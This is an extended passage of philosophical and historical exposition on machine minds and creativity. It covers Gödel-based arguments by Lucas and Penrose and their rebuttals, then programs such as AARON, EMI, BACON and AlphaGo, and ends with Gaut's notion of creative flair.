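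1. Suppose the system proves G. Then some number p is the code of that proof.
2. The system can check that p is such a code, so it also proves that G has a proof.
3. By the equivalence, it thereby proves the negation of G. It now proves both G and its negation, so it is inconsistent.
4. Therefore, if the system is consistent, it does not prove G. That is just what G says, so G is true.

Another system can still prove G, if only by taking it as an axiom. There are also more natural ways to go further. Koellner (2018) explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* that second-order arithmetic, which can make general statements about properties of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and so on. But each of these systems has its own Gödel sentence.

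### Lucas's argument

Lucas applied the theorem to machines as follows.

1. A machine has a definite stock of initial assumptions and of types of operation. So the statements of arithmetic it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
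4. So, for any such machine, there is something that a mind can do and the machine cannot.
5. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

An engineer could give the machine the missing sentence as a new axiom. Lucas replies that the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Programming the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences forever doesn't help, because a finite rule generates the additions, and a person can apply Gödel's method to the system that includes the rule. Turing had remarked in 1950 that outdoing one machine in this way is not the same as outdoing all machines at once. Lucas thought this irrelevant, because anyone who claims that the mind is a machine must say which machine, and Lucas can then look for that machine's Gödel sentence.

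The argument is harder to apply to machines that guess. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that would adopt unproved statements as provisional axioms and drop any that led to contradictions. Being able to revise its output does let a machine do more. For example, a program could list every polynomial equation as having no whole-number solution, and cross an equation off when it finds a solution. In the long run, its list settles on exactly the equations that have no such solution. A program that never withdraws an entry could not list exactly those equations. *Incompleteness Theorems via Turing Category* (Savelyev, 2024) gives this example and proves a version of Gödel's theorems for machines that correct themselves, using a somewhat stronger assumption than consistency. Lucas was therefore right that a machine does not escape Gödel's theorems merely by revising its output.

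### What the person is supposed to know

The mistake is in step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if the system is consistent. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument, and it is still the standard reply. The machine can match the person this far, because the reasoning is itself mathematics about numbers, and the system can prove the same conditional statement. Gödel's second theorem, that the system cannot prove its own consistency, follows from this, because if it could, it could also prove G, which it cannot do.

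To outdo the machine, a person would have to know that the machine's system is consistent. That is easy to believe of Peano arithmetic, which people have used for over a century. But the system Lucas needs would reproduce everything a human mathematician could ever prove, and no one could tell by reading its rules whether they led to a contradiction. Experts have misjudged much smaller systems. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested in a letter to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems would not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved the system inconsistent.

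Lucas saw the difficulty and had two replies. He answered Putnam's suggestion that people might be *inconsistent* machines by comparing human contradictions to a machine's occasional malfunctions. He argued that people withdraw their contradictions when they notice them, whereas a truly inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. He also argued that a mind may assert its own consistency on informal grounds, and can even decide to be consistent by resolving to remove any contradictions that appear.

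Resolving to remove contradictions does not guarantee that none remain, and a machine could follow the same policy. Lucas says a mind can still conclude on informal grounds that it is consistent, because Gödel's second theorem would prevent this only if the mind were a machine. But whether the mind is a machine is the question he set out to decide. Someone whose judgements all followed an unknown program might feel just as sure of being consistent, so the feeling does not show that there is no program.

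Machines can also escape the argument by being fallible. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) quotes Turing's 1951 remark that mathematicians cannot have the power of "sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method" without risking mistakes. A machine that may make mistakes can conjecture that a system is consistent, as people do, and will often be right. Gödel's theorem does not apply to such a machine if its statements contradict one another. Lucas objected that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, but this assumes that the machine draws every logical consequence of its errors, which neither people nor language models do.

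### The part that trust plays

A recent theorem about AI depends on the assumption that a machine is reliable. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider a system that examines computer programs and states whether each will eventually stop. The system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may reply "don't know". People *trust* it if they assume it is accurate. It reasons at *human level* only if it can solve every case for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can meet all three conditions.

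The simplest version of the proof uses a program that queries the system about whether the program itself will stop. The program runs for ever if the system answers that it will stop, and stops at once if the system gives any other answer. An accurate system can't answer that the program will stop, because the program would then run for ever. So the program does stop, and anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can prove this in a few lines.

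The paper distinguishes its result from Lucas's because it concerns only systems that people assume to be accurate. A human can prove that the program stops only by making that assumption, and a second machine that made it could give the same proof. The same problem arises when a person takes the system's place. If the program asks Alice, who is never wrong, whether it will stop, she can't answer that it will, although Bob can work out that it does. The difficulty comes from having to answer a question whose correct answer depends on one's own reply, and it affects people as much as machines.

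### Gödel's own conclusion

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued that the facts allow a person to be a machine, but that such a person could not find out which machine they were. Gödel had reached a similar position in a 1951 lecture, where he concluded that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine or there are absolutely unsolvable problems, meaning arithmetic problems that no human mind could settle by proof. He allowed that both might be true.

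Koellner sets out the reasoning. Suppose some machine produces exactly the mathematical statements that people could prove if they had unlimited time. Whatever people can really prove is true, so the machine produces only truths and is consistent. It therefore never produces the true statement that it is consistent. People can prove only what the machine produces, so they can't prove this statement either. If the mind is equivalent to a machine, there are mathematical truths that neither can prove.

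Gödel believed minds surpass machines, because he thought human reason would be irrational if people asked questions it could never answer. He did not claim to have proved this. He accepted that a single rule might generate all the mathematics people can know, although nobody could then be mathematically certain that everything it generated was true. In that case, people would mistake their inability to understand themselves for a sign that their minds were inexhaustible. Lucas gives no reason to reject this possibility.

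Koellner goes further and shows that stating the same assumptions more carefully will not rescue Lucas's argument. He describes a formal theory of what a system proves, what is true and what an idealised mind could prove. Its assumptions favour Lucas, since the idealised mind is never wrong and knows every truth of elementary logic, including truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Gödel's either-or conclusion follows from these assumptions, but the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson have shown that the stronger claim, that the mind surpasses every machine, does not.

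### Penrose's second argument

Penrose defended an argument like Lucas's in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he offered a new one, designed to avoid the standard reply. Mathematicians need only know that they themselves are sound, meaning that whatever they can establish by mathematical reasoning is true, without anyone having to inspect the machine's rules and see that they are consistent.

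Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, describes the position Penrose has to refute. An advocate of AI will naturally say that some sound formal system F captures human mathematical powers but cannot demonstrate that F is sound. If mathematicians could know that F captured their reasoning, they could infer from their own soundness that F was sound, and so do something F cannot. But they may not know this, so Penrose has to treat it as a supposition. For a mathematician called Ann, the argument goes roughly like this:

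1. Ann supposes that F captures all her mathematical reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Let F⁺ be F with the supposition added as an axiom. On the supposition, F⁺ is sound too, so its Gödel sentence is true.
4. Ann has now derived this sentence from the supposition. But if F captures her reasoning, whatever she can derive from the supposition is a theorem of F⁺.
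5. So F⁺ proves its own Gödel sentence, which no consistent system can do. The supposition must be false, whichever system F is.

Chalmers grants that people may be sound but objects to the premise that they know it. That premise leads to a contradiction even without any assumption about machines. Let S be the sentence "Ann cannot establish S". Suppose Ann knows that she can establish only truths. She can then reason that if she could establish S, S would be true, and so she could not establish it. She concludes that she cannot establish S. But that conclusion is S, so she has just established it. The contradiction in Penrose's argument may therefore come from the assumption about self-knowledge, in which case it is not evidence either way about whether Ann is a machine.

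Logicians have since looked for a version of the argument that avoids the paradox. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, points out that Penrose needs notions of truth and provability that apply to statements about truth and provability. Such notions produce paradoxes like "this sentence is false" unless they are restricted. Koellner constructs a consistent system, DTK, that restricts them. Gödel's either-or conclusion is provable in DTK, but Penrose's argument fails there. Stern, in *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, finds that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. He builds a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but thinks the resulting argument is implausible because it relies on a pathological feature of the theory.

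Corradini and Galvan, in *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022), derive a weaker form of Penrose's conclusion, that if such a formal system exists, the human mind knows at least one true, non-arithmetical statement that the system cannot derive. They acknowledge that DTK describes an idealised mind, and it is doubtful that actual people know what such a mind knows. Feferman, in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument*, praised Penrose's exposition of difficult ideas but was among the logicians who criticised the argument in detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is now wide consensus that arguments of this kind fail.

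### Non-computable physics in the brain

Penrose argued that if mathematicians can do what no computer can, and they do it with their brains, then brains must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he proposed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in the brain and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics.

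Penrose's argument requires new physical laws that are not computable. Quantum effects alone would not be enough, because a digital computer can calculate the standard equations of quantum mechanics to any desired accuracy, though often far too slowly to be practical. Campero and colleagues list a need for non-computable abilities and a need for quantum properties as separate objections to digital consciousness.

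The idea of non-computable physics is not absurd. Savelyev notes that in classical mechanics, some problems about flowing fluids and about bodies moving under one another's gravity have no general algorithm. But a more accurate theory might make the same processes computable, and nobody has identified a process in the brain that a computer could not simulate. Penrose expects one mainly because of the argument from Gödel, without which his proposal is a conjecture about the physics of the brain.

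Savelyev also considers a mathematician who has mapped every relevant detail of her brain, knows the physics and can define the set of statements she will eventually accept for good. She asserts that this set is sound. Savelyev proves that, if the set is consistent in a strong sense, the mathematician cannot prove that a computer could generate it, even a computer that corrects its mistakes. But she may still be a machine even if she cannot prove it. It is also unclear why she should go on asserting her own soundness after seeing how her brain arrived at her opinions.

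### Can a system verify its own consistency?

Lucas's critics had mostly accepted his premise that a machine cannot prove its own consistency, and had doubted that people do any better. The logician Sergei Artemov challenges that premise in *Provability of Consistency* (2026), arguing that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency if "consistency" has its original meaning.

The usual consistency formula states that, for every x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Peano's axioms hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold for structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and in those structures "every x" includes the extra numbers too. In some of them the formula is false, because one of the extra numbers satisfies the arithmetical condition for being the code of a proof of 0 = 1. That number does not correspond to any proof that a person or a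 machine could write down, since real proofs are finite. Artemov says that the mathematician David Hilbert, who first asked for consistency proofs of this kind, was concerned only with real proofs. Artemov therefore expresses consistency as an endless series of statements: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on.

Logicians already knew that Peano arithmetic proves each statement in this series separately. Artemov gives one procedure that constructs the proof for any number, and proves within Peano arithmetic that the procedure always works. Given the code of an alleged proof, the procedure finds how complex the proof's formulas are and chooses a definition of truth that works up to that complexity. It then shows that each line is true by that definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true, it cannot be one of the lines.

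Gödel's theorem still holds, and Peano arithmetic does not prove its own Gödel sentence. Going from "every statement in this series has a proof" to "every statement in this series is true" requires assuming that proofs in Peano arithmetic are reliable, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove in general.

Artemov concludes that his result refutes the Lucas–Penrose argument because it shows that machines can establish their own consistency. The result does undermine the popular idea that Gödel showed machines cannot check themselves. But Lucas's argument needs only one sentence that the machine cannot prove and a person can see to be true, and the Gödel sentence is still unprovable in the system. The objection to Lucas is therefore still that people may not know this sentence is true either.

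It is also uncertain how much reassurance the self-check gives. Artemov describes a trick procedure that passes the same formal test. If a number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, the procedure uses that contradiction to derive the statement that the number is not the code of such a proof. Only informal judgement about the reasoning behind each procedure can distinguish Artemov's own from the trick. He replies that the usual approach also needs informal judgement, because logicians have to exclude contrived formulas that look like statements of consistency. The reply is fair, but a machine still could not rely on the formal check alone.

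### How far the argument reaches

If the argument were sound, it would have a wider scope than any other in this debate. Looking back on it in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) says he aimed to show that minds are not Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step procedure, so the argument would cover every digital computer, present or future, whether it ran a fixed program, a neural network or a brain emulation.

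Lucas allows one exception to his argument. A very complex artefact might cease to be predictable even in principle and begin to have "a mind of its own", but he says it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. Lucas would still have to count today's neural networks as machines, because their outputs, however surprising, follow from their parameters, their input and any random choices.

Yet the argument does not identify any work that machines cannot produce. Lucas says that any single piece of mind-like behaviour could be simulated by a machine, but that no one machine could simulate them all. A file containing all the proofs, novels and symphonies that people will make before the year 3000 would be finite, so some program would print it, although nobody could write that program now without knowing what the file contains. The argument therefore concerns what an idealised mind could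 do given endless time, and the proofs that AI systems find do not test it, however famous the problem.

Koellner sets aside creativity and considers only which mathematical statements a mind could produce. The closest link to creativity is the search for new axioms. The usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether every set in a certain large family of sets of real numbers has a well-defined size. In the 1980s, set theorists showed that every set in the family does have one if we add axioms asserting that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Many set theorists, though not all, find these axioms plausible. In Boden's terms, adopting them transforms the conceptual space of mathematics.

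Gödel's theorem implies that this work can never be complete, because no consistent list of axioms that a program could generate will yield every truth of arithmetic. But this would give people an advantage over machines only if people had an endless supply of reliable new axioms that no program could match, and neither Lucas nor Penrose has shown that they do. The theorem also does not prevent a machine from proposing a new axiom and, like a mathematician, sometimes being wrong.

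## Programs that drew, composed and played Go, from the 1970s to AlphaGo

Lucas allowed that a machine could simulate any single piece of mind-like behaviour. From the 1970s, a few artists and programmers set out to make machines do things people had always called creative. Their programs gave both sides concrete examples to argue about, because anyone could look at the drawings or listen to the music and ask how the program had made them.

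### AARON's rules

Harold Cohen was an established British painter when he began writing the drawing program AARON. In *The Further Exploits of AARON, Painter*, Cohen (1995) says he wanted to know the minimum a set of marks needs for people to see it as an image. The first versions could tell closed shapes from open ones, and chose each new line based on what they had already drawn. In 1980 Cohen studied how young children scribble, and noticed that at some point the line moves outwards and becomes an outline around the rest. He failed to simulate this, but it led him to have AARON construct a simple core figure and then trace a path around it. The results looked so much like objects that AARON seemed to be drawing from experience of the world.

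AARON had no such experience. When Cohen wanted it to draw people, he measured points on medical illustrations of the skeleton and wrote rules for how joints move and bodies balance. Other rules determined which parts of a body hide others. In a simplified example from Cohen, the left wrist is nearer the viewer than the left elbow, and the elbow is nearer than the left shoulder. If the wrist also appears to the right of the left shoulder and no higher than the right shoulder, the arm hides the torso, so AARON must draw the arm first. The figures varied because Cohen gave AARON ranges for things like posture and let it pick within them.

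Cohen struggled for years to program AARON to use colour, because he couldn't say how he chose colours himself. He made progress once he realised that he could put one part of his practice into words, namely that how light or dark a colour is matters more than its hue. By his account, rules based on brightness had made AARON a modestly able colourist by the end of 1992. Boden quotes him as saying later that he was a first-class colourist but AARON was a "world-class" one. He had first wanted its pictures to pass for a person's but, as Joanne McNeil recounts in *The Yale Review*, he came to prefer the ones that looked as if their maker was seeing the world for the first time.

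London's Tate Gallery showed AARON's work in 1983, and the Computer History Museum's *Can Computers Create?* describes a heated debate over whether AARON or Cohen was the artist. Cohen thought AARON proved that machines can do some things people had assumed require thought. This seems right, although AARON could draw only the kinds of thing Cohen had described to it. He did not think it proved that machines can be creative.

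### New music from old scores

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wanted a program that would find the rules of a style in existing music, so he wouldn't have to write them all himself. He began Experiments in Musical Intelligence, known as EMI or Emmy, in 1981.

The idea of recombining music was old. A dice game by Mozart supplies 176 bars and lets the dice choose one of eleven at each of sixteen points. This gives 11¹⁶ possible pieces, or about 46 quadrillion, and they all work because Mozart wrote the bars to fit together. Ordinary music does not come apart so easily. When Cope, in *Recombinant Music*, shuffled the beats of two Mozart sonata movements at random, the result was gibberish. EMI avoids this in three steps:

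1. It looks for "signatures", short patterns that recur across a composer's works. To find them, it compares the steps between notes and ignores the notes themselves. Two bars of one Mozart sonata have steps, in semitones, of 0, −1, +1, +4, −3, +1 and 0, −1, +1, +3, −2, +1. They share fewer than half their notes, but no step differs by more than one semitone, so EMI can count them as the same pattern. It keeps signatures whole and in their usual place, often near the end of a phrase.
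2. It labels the remaining fragments by their harmonic function. A fragment may, for example, rest on the home chord or lead back to it.
3. It takes the order of functions from one existing work and fills each slot with a fragment of the right kind, which may come from another work. It then shifts the pitches so that the fragments join smoothly.

Cope still made important choices. He had to decide how strictly EMI matched patterns, because matching that was too strict missed signatures and matching that was too loose accepted patterns unrelated to the composer's style. He also chose source works that resembled one another, and for one Mozart imitation he prescribed where phrases would repeat.

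In the autumn of 1997, the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces to an audience at the University of Oregon, one by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband, the music theorist Steve Larson. According to Garcia (2015), in *Algorithmic Music*, the audience took EMI's piece for Bach's and Larson's for the computer's. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who presided, held similar votes in his lectures, and reports in *Sounds Like Bach* that about two-thirds of his listeners usually identified the genuine Bach. If they were choosing between two pieces, they would be expected to reach that score if a third of them could tell and the rest guessed. Experts did not always do better. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory staff took an EMI mazurka for Chopin's.

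These were demonstrations more than experiments. Each used a few short, hand-picked pieces, and a roomful of experts misjudging one pair of mazurkas is weak evidence about EMI's other mazurkas. Length also mattered. In a New York Times report by George Johnson, which circulated online as *Silicon Bach* (1998), Hofstadter says that three seconds of EMI sound like Bach, but twenty or thirty seconds don't make sense. Still, the votes show that trained listeners cannot always tell when a piece has no human composer. Some people rejected EMI's music without listening to it. Cope (1999), in *Facing the Music*, recalls a local reviewer who did so two weeks before a concert.

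### Hofstadter changes his mind

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter argued that a program able to write music like Chopin's or Bach's would have to make its own way through the world and feel joy and loneliness itself. According to UC Santa Cruz (1996), he believed in the early 1980s that a program would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to compose deep and original music or become world chess champion. Deep Blue, which had neither, beat the world chess champion in 1997.

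By then Hofstadter had begun to doubt the musical half of the prediction. In 1995 he came across an EMI mazurka in one of Cope's books and played it several times on the piano. It seemed to him new, expressive and unmistakably like Chopin, although EMI had never heard a note or felt anything. He feared that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought, but he did not conclude that EMI had an inner life.

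A less gloomy explanation is that the feeling in EMI's mazurkas came from Chopin, who had experience of life and whose mazurkas supplied the fragments. If so, EMI shows that a program can pass on what a composer put into the music without having lived through anything itself. It doesn't settle whether anyone could have written the first mazurkas without such experience. Hofstadter took some comfort from EMI's inability to generate a style of its own, but not much, because he suspected that human composers also work largely with borrowed phrases.

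### Boden's four questions

Boden thinks that people who quote Lovelace's remark about the Analytical Engine originating nothing are usually asking several things at once. In *The Creative Mind* (1990), she separates four questions:

1. Can ideas from computing help us understand how human creativity is possible?
2. Could a computer ever do things that at least appear to be creative?
3. Could a computer ever appear to recognise creativity, for instance in a poem?
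4. Could a computer ever *really* be creative, or does the originality always belong to the programmer?

Boden answers yes to the first three and treats them as scientific questions. AARON and EMI are good evidence for her answer to the second. There was less evidence for the third, but Hofstadter's analogy program could at least rank its answers. The program might be told that ABC changes to ABD and asked what XYZ should change to. Z has no next letter, so it sometimes worked from the other end of the alphabet. It then replaced X with the letter before it to give WYZ, an answer Boden calls surprisingly elegant.

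She regards only the fourth question as philosophical, and says nobody can currently answer it. It depends on what meaning is, whether science can explain consciousness and whether people could ever accept a computer as part of their moral community. Separating it from the others is useful because people who will never agree about it can still agree about what AARON's pictures look like. But the fourth question also has a factual part, which is how much of a work's originality came from the programmer.

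### Who supplied the possibilities?

Cohen wrote every rule that AARON followed, so a critic could say that he had supplied the conceptual space and AARON only explored it. This criticism is even stronger against BACON, a family of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues began developing in the mid-1970s. BACON found Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. If two quantities rose together, BACON tried dividing one by the other, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried multiplying them.

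If three planets have distances D of 1, 4 and 9 and periods P of 1, 8 and 27, in suitable units, D and P rise together, so BACON calculates D/P and gets 1, ½ and ⅓. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those and gets D³/P², which is 1 for every planet, in line with Kepler's third law.

Finding a combination of the numbers that stays constant takes little genius once somebody has decided to look for one. Boden accepts that the programmers gave BACON the question. The greater achievement of Galileo and his successors was to ask whether mathematics describes the physical world at all.

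Programs that rewrite their own rules make it harder to say what the programmer supplied. In 1991 the computer artist Karl Sims built a program that displayed twelve images at a time. A person chose one or two, and the program made the next twelve by randomly changing the code that had produced the chosen images. Some changes put one whole image-making program inside another, so the new images could look nothing like the ones they came from. This made the program too inventive for artists who wanted to develop a style, because unwanted features kept appearing. The sculptor William Latham allowed only small changes, such as altering a number, and got forms that he could not have imagined but that still looked like his work.

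A critic can reply that Sims did fix the larger space of everything his program's changes could produce. But the designer of such a large space earns little credit for any particular thing in it, just as the Romans earn little credit for *Middlemarch* even though it is written in their alphabet.

A better objection is that a person still had to choose which images survived. In a short article for the website IAI, Boden says that the key problem for computers is judging what is relevant or valuable, not transformation, since programs can alter their own rules. If a programmer can state what counts as good, the machine can choose too. Daniel Hillis evolved procedures for sorting lists this way, because a program can easily check whether a list is in order.

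### Skills that nobody can write down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and, with his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986) that hand-written rules were the wrong way to capture skill. Learner drivers change gear when the speedometer reaches a certain number. Experienced drivers do it by feel, allowing for the hill, the load and the sound of the engine, and usually can't explain how. If pressed for a rule, they tend to give the one they learned as beginners.

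Dreyfus argued that adding more rules doesn't solve the problem, because every rule holds only when other things are equal. A program would need further rules to decide when they are equal, and those rules would have exceptions of their own. He thought people escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which make some things stand out as relevant.

Cohen expected Dreyfus to object that art requires self-awareness and that programs have none. Dreyfus's main argument is stronger, and Cohen's own trouble with colour illustrates it. But the argument shows only that nobody can write down the skill. To conclude that no program could have it, one must also assume that a program can get a skill only from someone's description of it.

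Chess programs can win without a description of how masters play. Dreyfus observed that masters zero in on the promising part of the board, whereas programs count through the possible moves. Deep Blue won by counting through about 200 million positions a second. Learning also avoids the need to describe the skill, and is closer to what people do. A neural network acquires the skill through training, and its fixed rules contain nothing about gears or chess.

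When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, Dreyfus took them seriously but doubted that they would generalise as people do. He told the story of a network trained to spot tanks in photographs, which learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the photographer had taken the tank pictures in cloudy weather. Bozenhard, who treats the story as a legend, points out that human teachers face the same difficulty. In an example of Wittgenstein's, a pupil who has learned to count in twos does so correctly up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. No finite number of correct answers can prove which rule a learner has picked up. Dreyfus could reply that real pupils seldom make this mistake, since they share so much with their teachers. His worry is reasonable, but it concerns what a particular network will learn from particular data, which has to be tested by training the network.

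### How AlphaGo chose its moves

Go was a good test. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory. There are about 250 possible moves at each turn and about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, compared with some 10⁸⁰ atoms in the known universe, so a program can't get far by checking every move. Strong players also could not explain their judgement well enough for anyone to program it. Halina (2021) recounts in *Insightful artificial intelligence* that no machine had beaten a professional before October 2015, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui.

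AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network, a policy network that suggested moves and a value network that estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained the policy network on 28.4 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the next move 56 per cent of the time. The network then played millions of games against earlier versions of itself, and the training adjusted it towards moves that led to wins. The value network learned from 30 million positions, each from a different self-played game, because a network that saw many positions from one game memorised the result.

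During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game. It followed a sequence of promising moves to a new position, then evaluated it using the value network and a fast simulation of the rest of the game. It used the result to update its estimates of how good the moves leading there were. After many repetitions, it played the move it had examined most often.

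The search also gave each move a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability the policy network assigned to the move and N is the number of times the search had tried it. If the favourite has a P of one half, an odd-looking move has a P of one in ten thousand, and their estimated values are equal, the search first tries the odd move after trying the favourite about 5,000 times. If the odd move then turns out well, the search keeps returning to it. AlphaGo could therefore play a move that its training on human games had led it to rate as very unlikely.

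### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players learn to use the third line to take territory and the fourth to gain influence, so commentators at first suspected a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. AlphaGo won the game and later won the match by four games to one.

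David Silver, who led the project, looked up how AlphaGo had rated the move. According to Cade Metz's report in *Wired*, it had put the chance that a human would play it at about one in ten thousand. That figure measured only how unusual the move was for a human, and AlphaGo had to search to work out how good it was. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a brilliant move that AlphaGo had rated as equally unlikely, so people can find such moves too.

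AlphaGo had trained on human games, so a critic could still credit those games for its ideas. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started with only the rules of Go and random play. A single network suggested moves and predicted the winner, and a tree search improved on its suggestions. The network was then trained to match the search's choices and predict the results of the games, so the next search began from better suggestions. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, and AlphaZero applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well.

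DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero found several *joseki*, standard sequences of moves that human players had worked out over centuries, and later played variations unknown to those players more often. AlphaGo Zero was not trained on human games, so even the known joseki were new to it, and apparently no one had played the other variations before. People supplied the rules, the training method and the goal of winning, but they did not supply the moves.

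### What AlphaGo did not understand

Halina compares AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight. In one experiment, food hangs from a perch on a long string. Some ravens, on their first attempt, pull up a length of string, stand on it and repeat this until they reach the food. Researchers who call this insight suppose that the bird can run through the actions in its head before trying them. They also suppose that it understands some general properties of objects, which it could use to solve quite different problems.

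Halina thinks AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its search tries out moves, including ones it wasn't trained to favor, and rejects the bad ones without playing them. But it lacks understanding that carries over from one domain to another. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. People who know ordinary Go can usually adapt to this, but AlphaGo can't, because it has learned only one game on one board with one way of scoring.

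The same is true of AlphaZero once it has trained on a game. DeepMind could presumably have trained it on Tibetan Go from the start, so the lack of transfer is not a limit on what the method can learn. But AlphaZero would need more training to absorb a rule that a person grasps from one sentence. The lack of understanding can matter even in ordinary Go. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a very strong Go program built on AlphaZero's methods. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, and a strong amateur later learned to beat KataGo with the same trick of slowly encircling a group of stones.

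Halina nevertheless credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, because it upset much of what Go players believed. It repeatedly played along the second line, which a proverb calls the route to defeat, and it left local exchanges earlier than professionals thought wise. Halina suggests that proverbs and standard sequences help people learn but also make alternatives harder to see. AlphaGo learned from human games, but its self-play took it far beyond these guides.

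Whether this counts as transformation depends on which conceptual space one means. AlphaGo never broke a rule of Go, so it was only exploring the space of legal games. But it changed the smaller space of moves that players thought worth considering. AlphaGo Zero did not start with the players' assumptions, so it could change how they thought without having to give up those assumptions itself. Kekulé, by contrast, had to give up an assumption of his own to arrive at the benzene ring. Someone who thinks transformation requires this can consistently deny that AlphaGo Zero achieved it, but that objection is about how the program found its moves and does not imply any limit on how good they could be.

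### Fixed rules and a clear winner

People who believe in a limit often reply that Go is a special case. Its rules are fixed and every game has a clear winner, so a machine can try things millions of times and find out each time whether they worked. Poems and scientific theories have no such score. This explains well why AlphaGo succeeded and why nobody has used the same method to build a machine that writes great novels.

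In training a program to play a game, the result of each game matters more than the rules. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero learned to play Go, chess and shogi at least as well as AlphaZero without being given the rules to use in its planning. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves from experience, but its training still required the result of each game.

Anyone who defends a limit in principle with this reply concedes that a machine can find new, surprising and valuable ideas that no person gave it, and can do so without a body, a childhood or any human examples. They can claim only that machines cannot be creative at tasks where no program can reliably judge the results. That limit moves whenever someone builds a program that judges them better. It also leaves machines free to prove theorems, though perhaps not to choose which theorems are worth proving.

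The reply is most convincing where creative work includes deciding what counts as good. The Impressionists succeeded by persuading people to accept different standards from those of the Paris Salon, which had rejected many of their pictures. AlphaGo changed how people try to win at Go, but it could not propose that a beautiful game might be worth more than a win.

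## Whether creating requires agency, curiosity or experience, 2010 to 2026

Someone can agree that AlphaGo found new and excellent moves and still deny that it was creative, because they think creativity takes more than producing good new things. The philosopher Berys Gaut, who came up with the spilled paint example, has since added examples from nature. In a 2018 passage that Brainard quotes, he points out that oysters produce beautiful new pearls and that movements of the Earth's crust produce unique diamonds. The pearls and diamonds are new and valuable, but Gaut denies that the oyster or the crust is creative. He thinks they lack agency, since an oyster, for example, does not make its pearl to achieve an aim.

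Something can happen non-accidentally without agency. Brainard's houseplants grow towards her window, which is no accident, but they don't do it intentionally. An image generator that produces unicorns whenever someone asks for them clearly doesn't do so by accident, unlike the spilled paint, but it may still lack agency, as the houseplants do.

### Gaut's "flair"

Gaut says that a creative maker works with "flair", and he explains the term mainly through cases that lack it. Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, sets out four of them:

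- The spilled paint makes a good picture by luck, so the picture fulfils no purpose.
- Charles Goodyear looks for a way to improve rubber by mixing it with one available material after another, which Gaut thinks takes no skill or understanding.
- Someone paints by numbers and has no room for judgement.
- A chimpanzee keeps adding paint until its trainer takes the picture away, because it can't tell when the picture is good.

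Gaut thought that Deep Blue failed in the same way as Goodyear, because it searched mechanically through chess positions. Helliwell finds AlphaGo harder to dismiss, because its networks pick out promising moves before it searches. Some image generators even include an evaluator, a second network that scores how well each generated image would fit among the training pictures. These scores are then used to improve the network that makes the images. Helliwell concludes that a machine could have flair if skill can substitute for understanding.

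Gaut doubted that it could, because he suspected that computers understand nothing. He was relying on John Searle's 1980 argument that following a program is not enough for understanding, since someone who knows no Chinese could answer written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Philosophers still disagree about this argument. But Searle's example stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so even if he is right, his argument is no reason to expect worse work from computers.

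Gaut also holds that a creative person cannot know in advance both precisely what she is aiming at and precisely how to achieve it. Brainard illustrates this with two carpenters. One copies an ornate dollhouse from a book of plans, while the other starts with a vague idea and works out the rest as she goes. Both dollhouses are beautiful, but only the improvised one is creative. A composer who finishes a piece in her head before writing it down is not a counterexample, because she did the creative work before she started writing.

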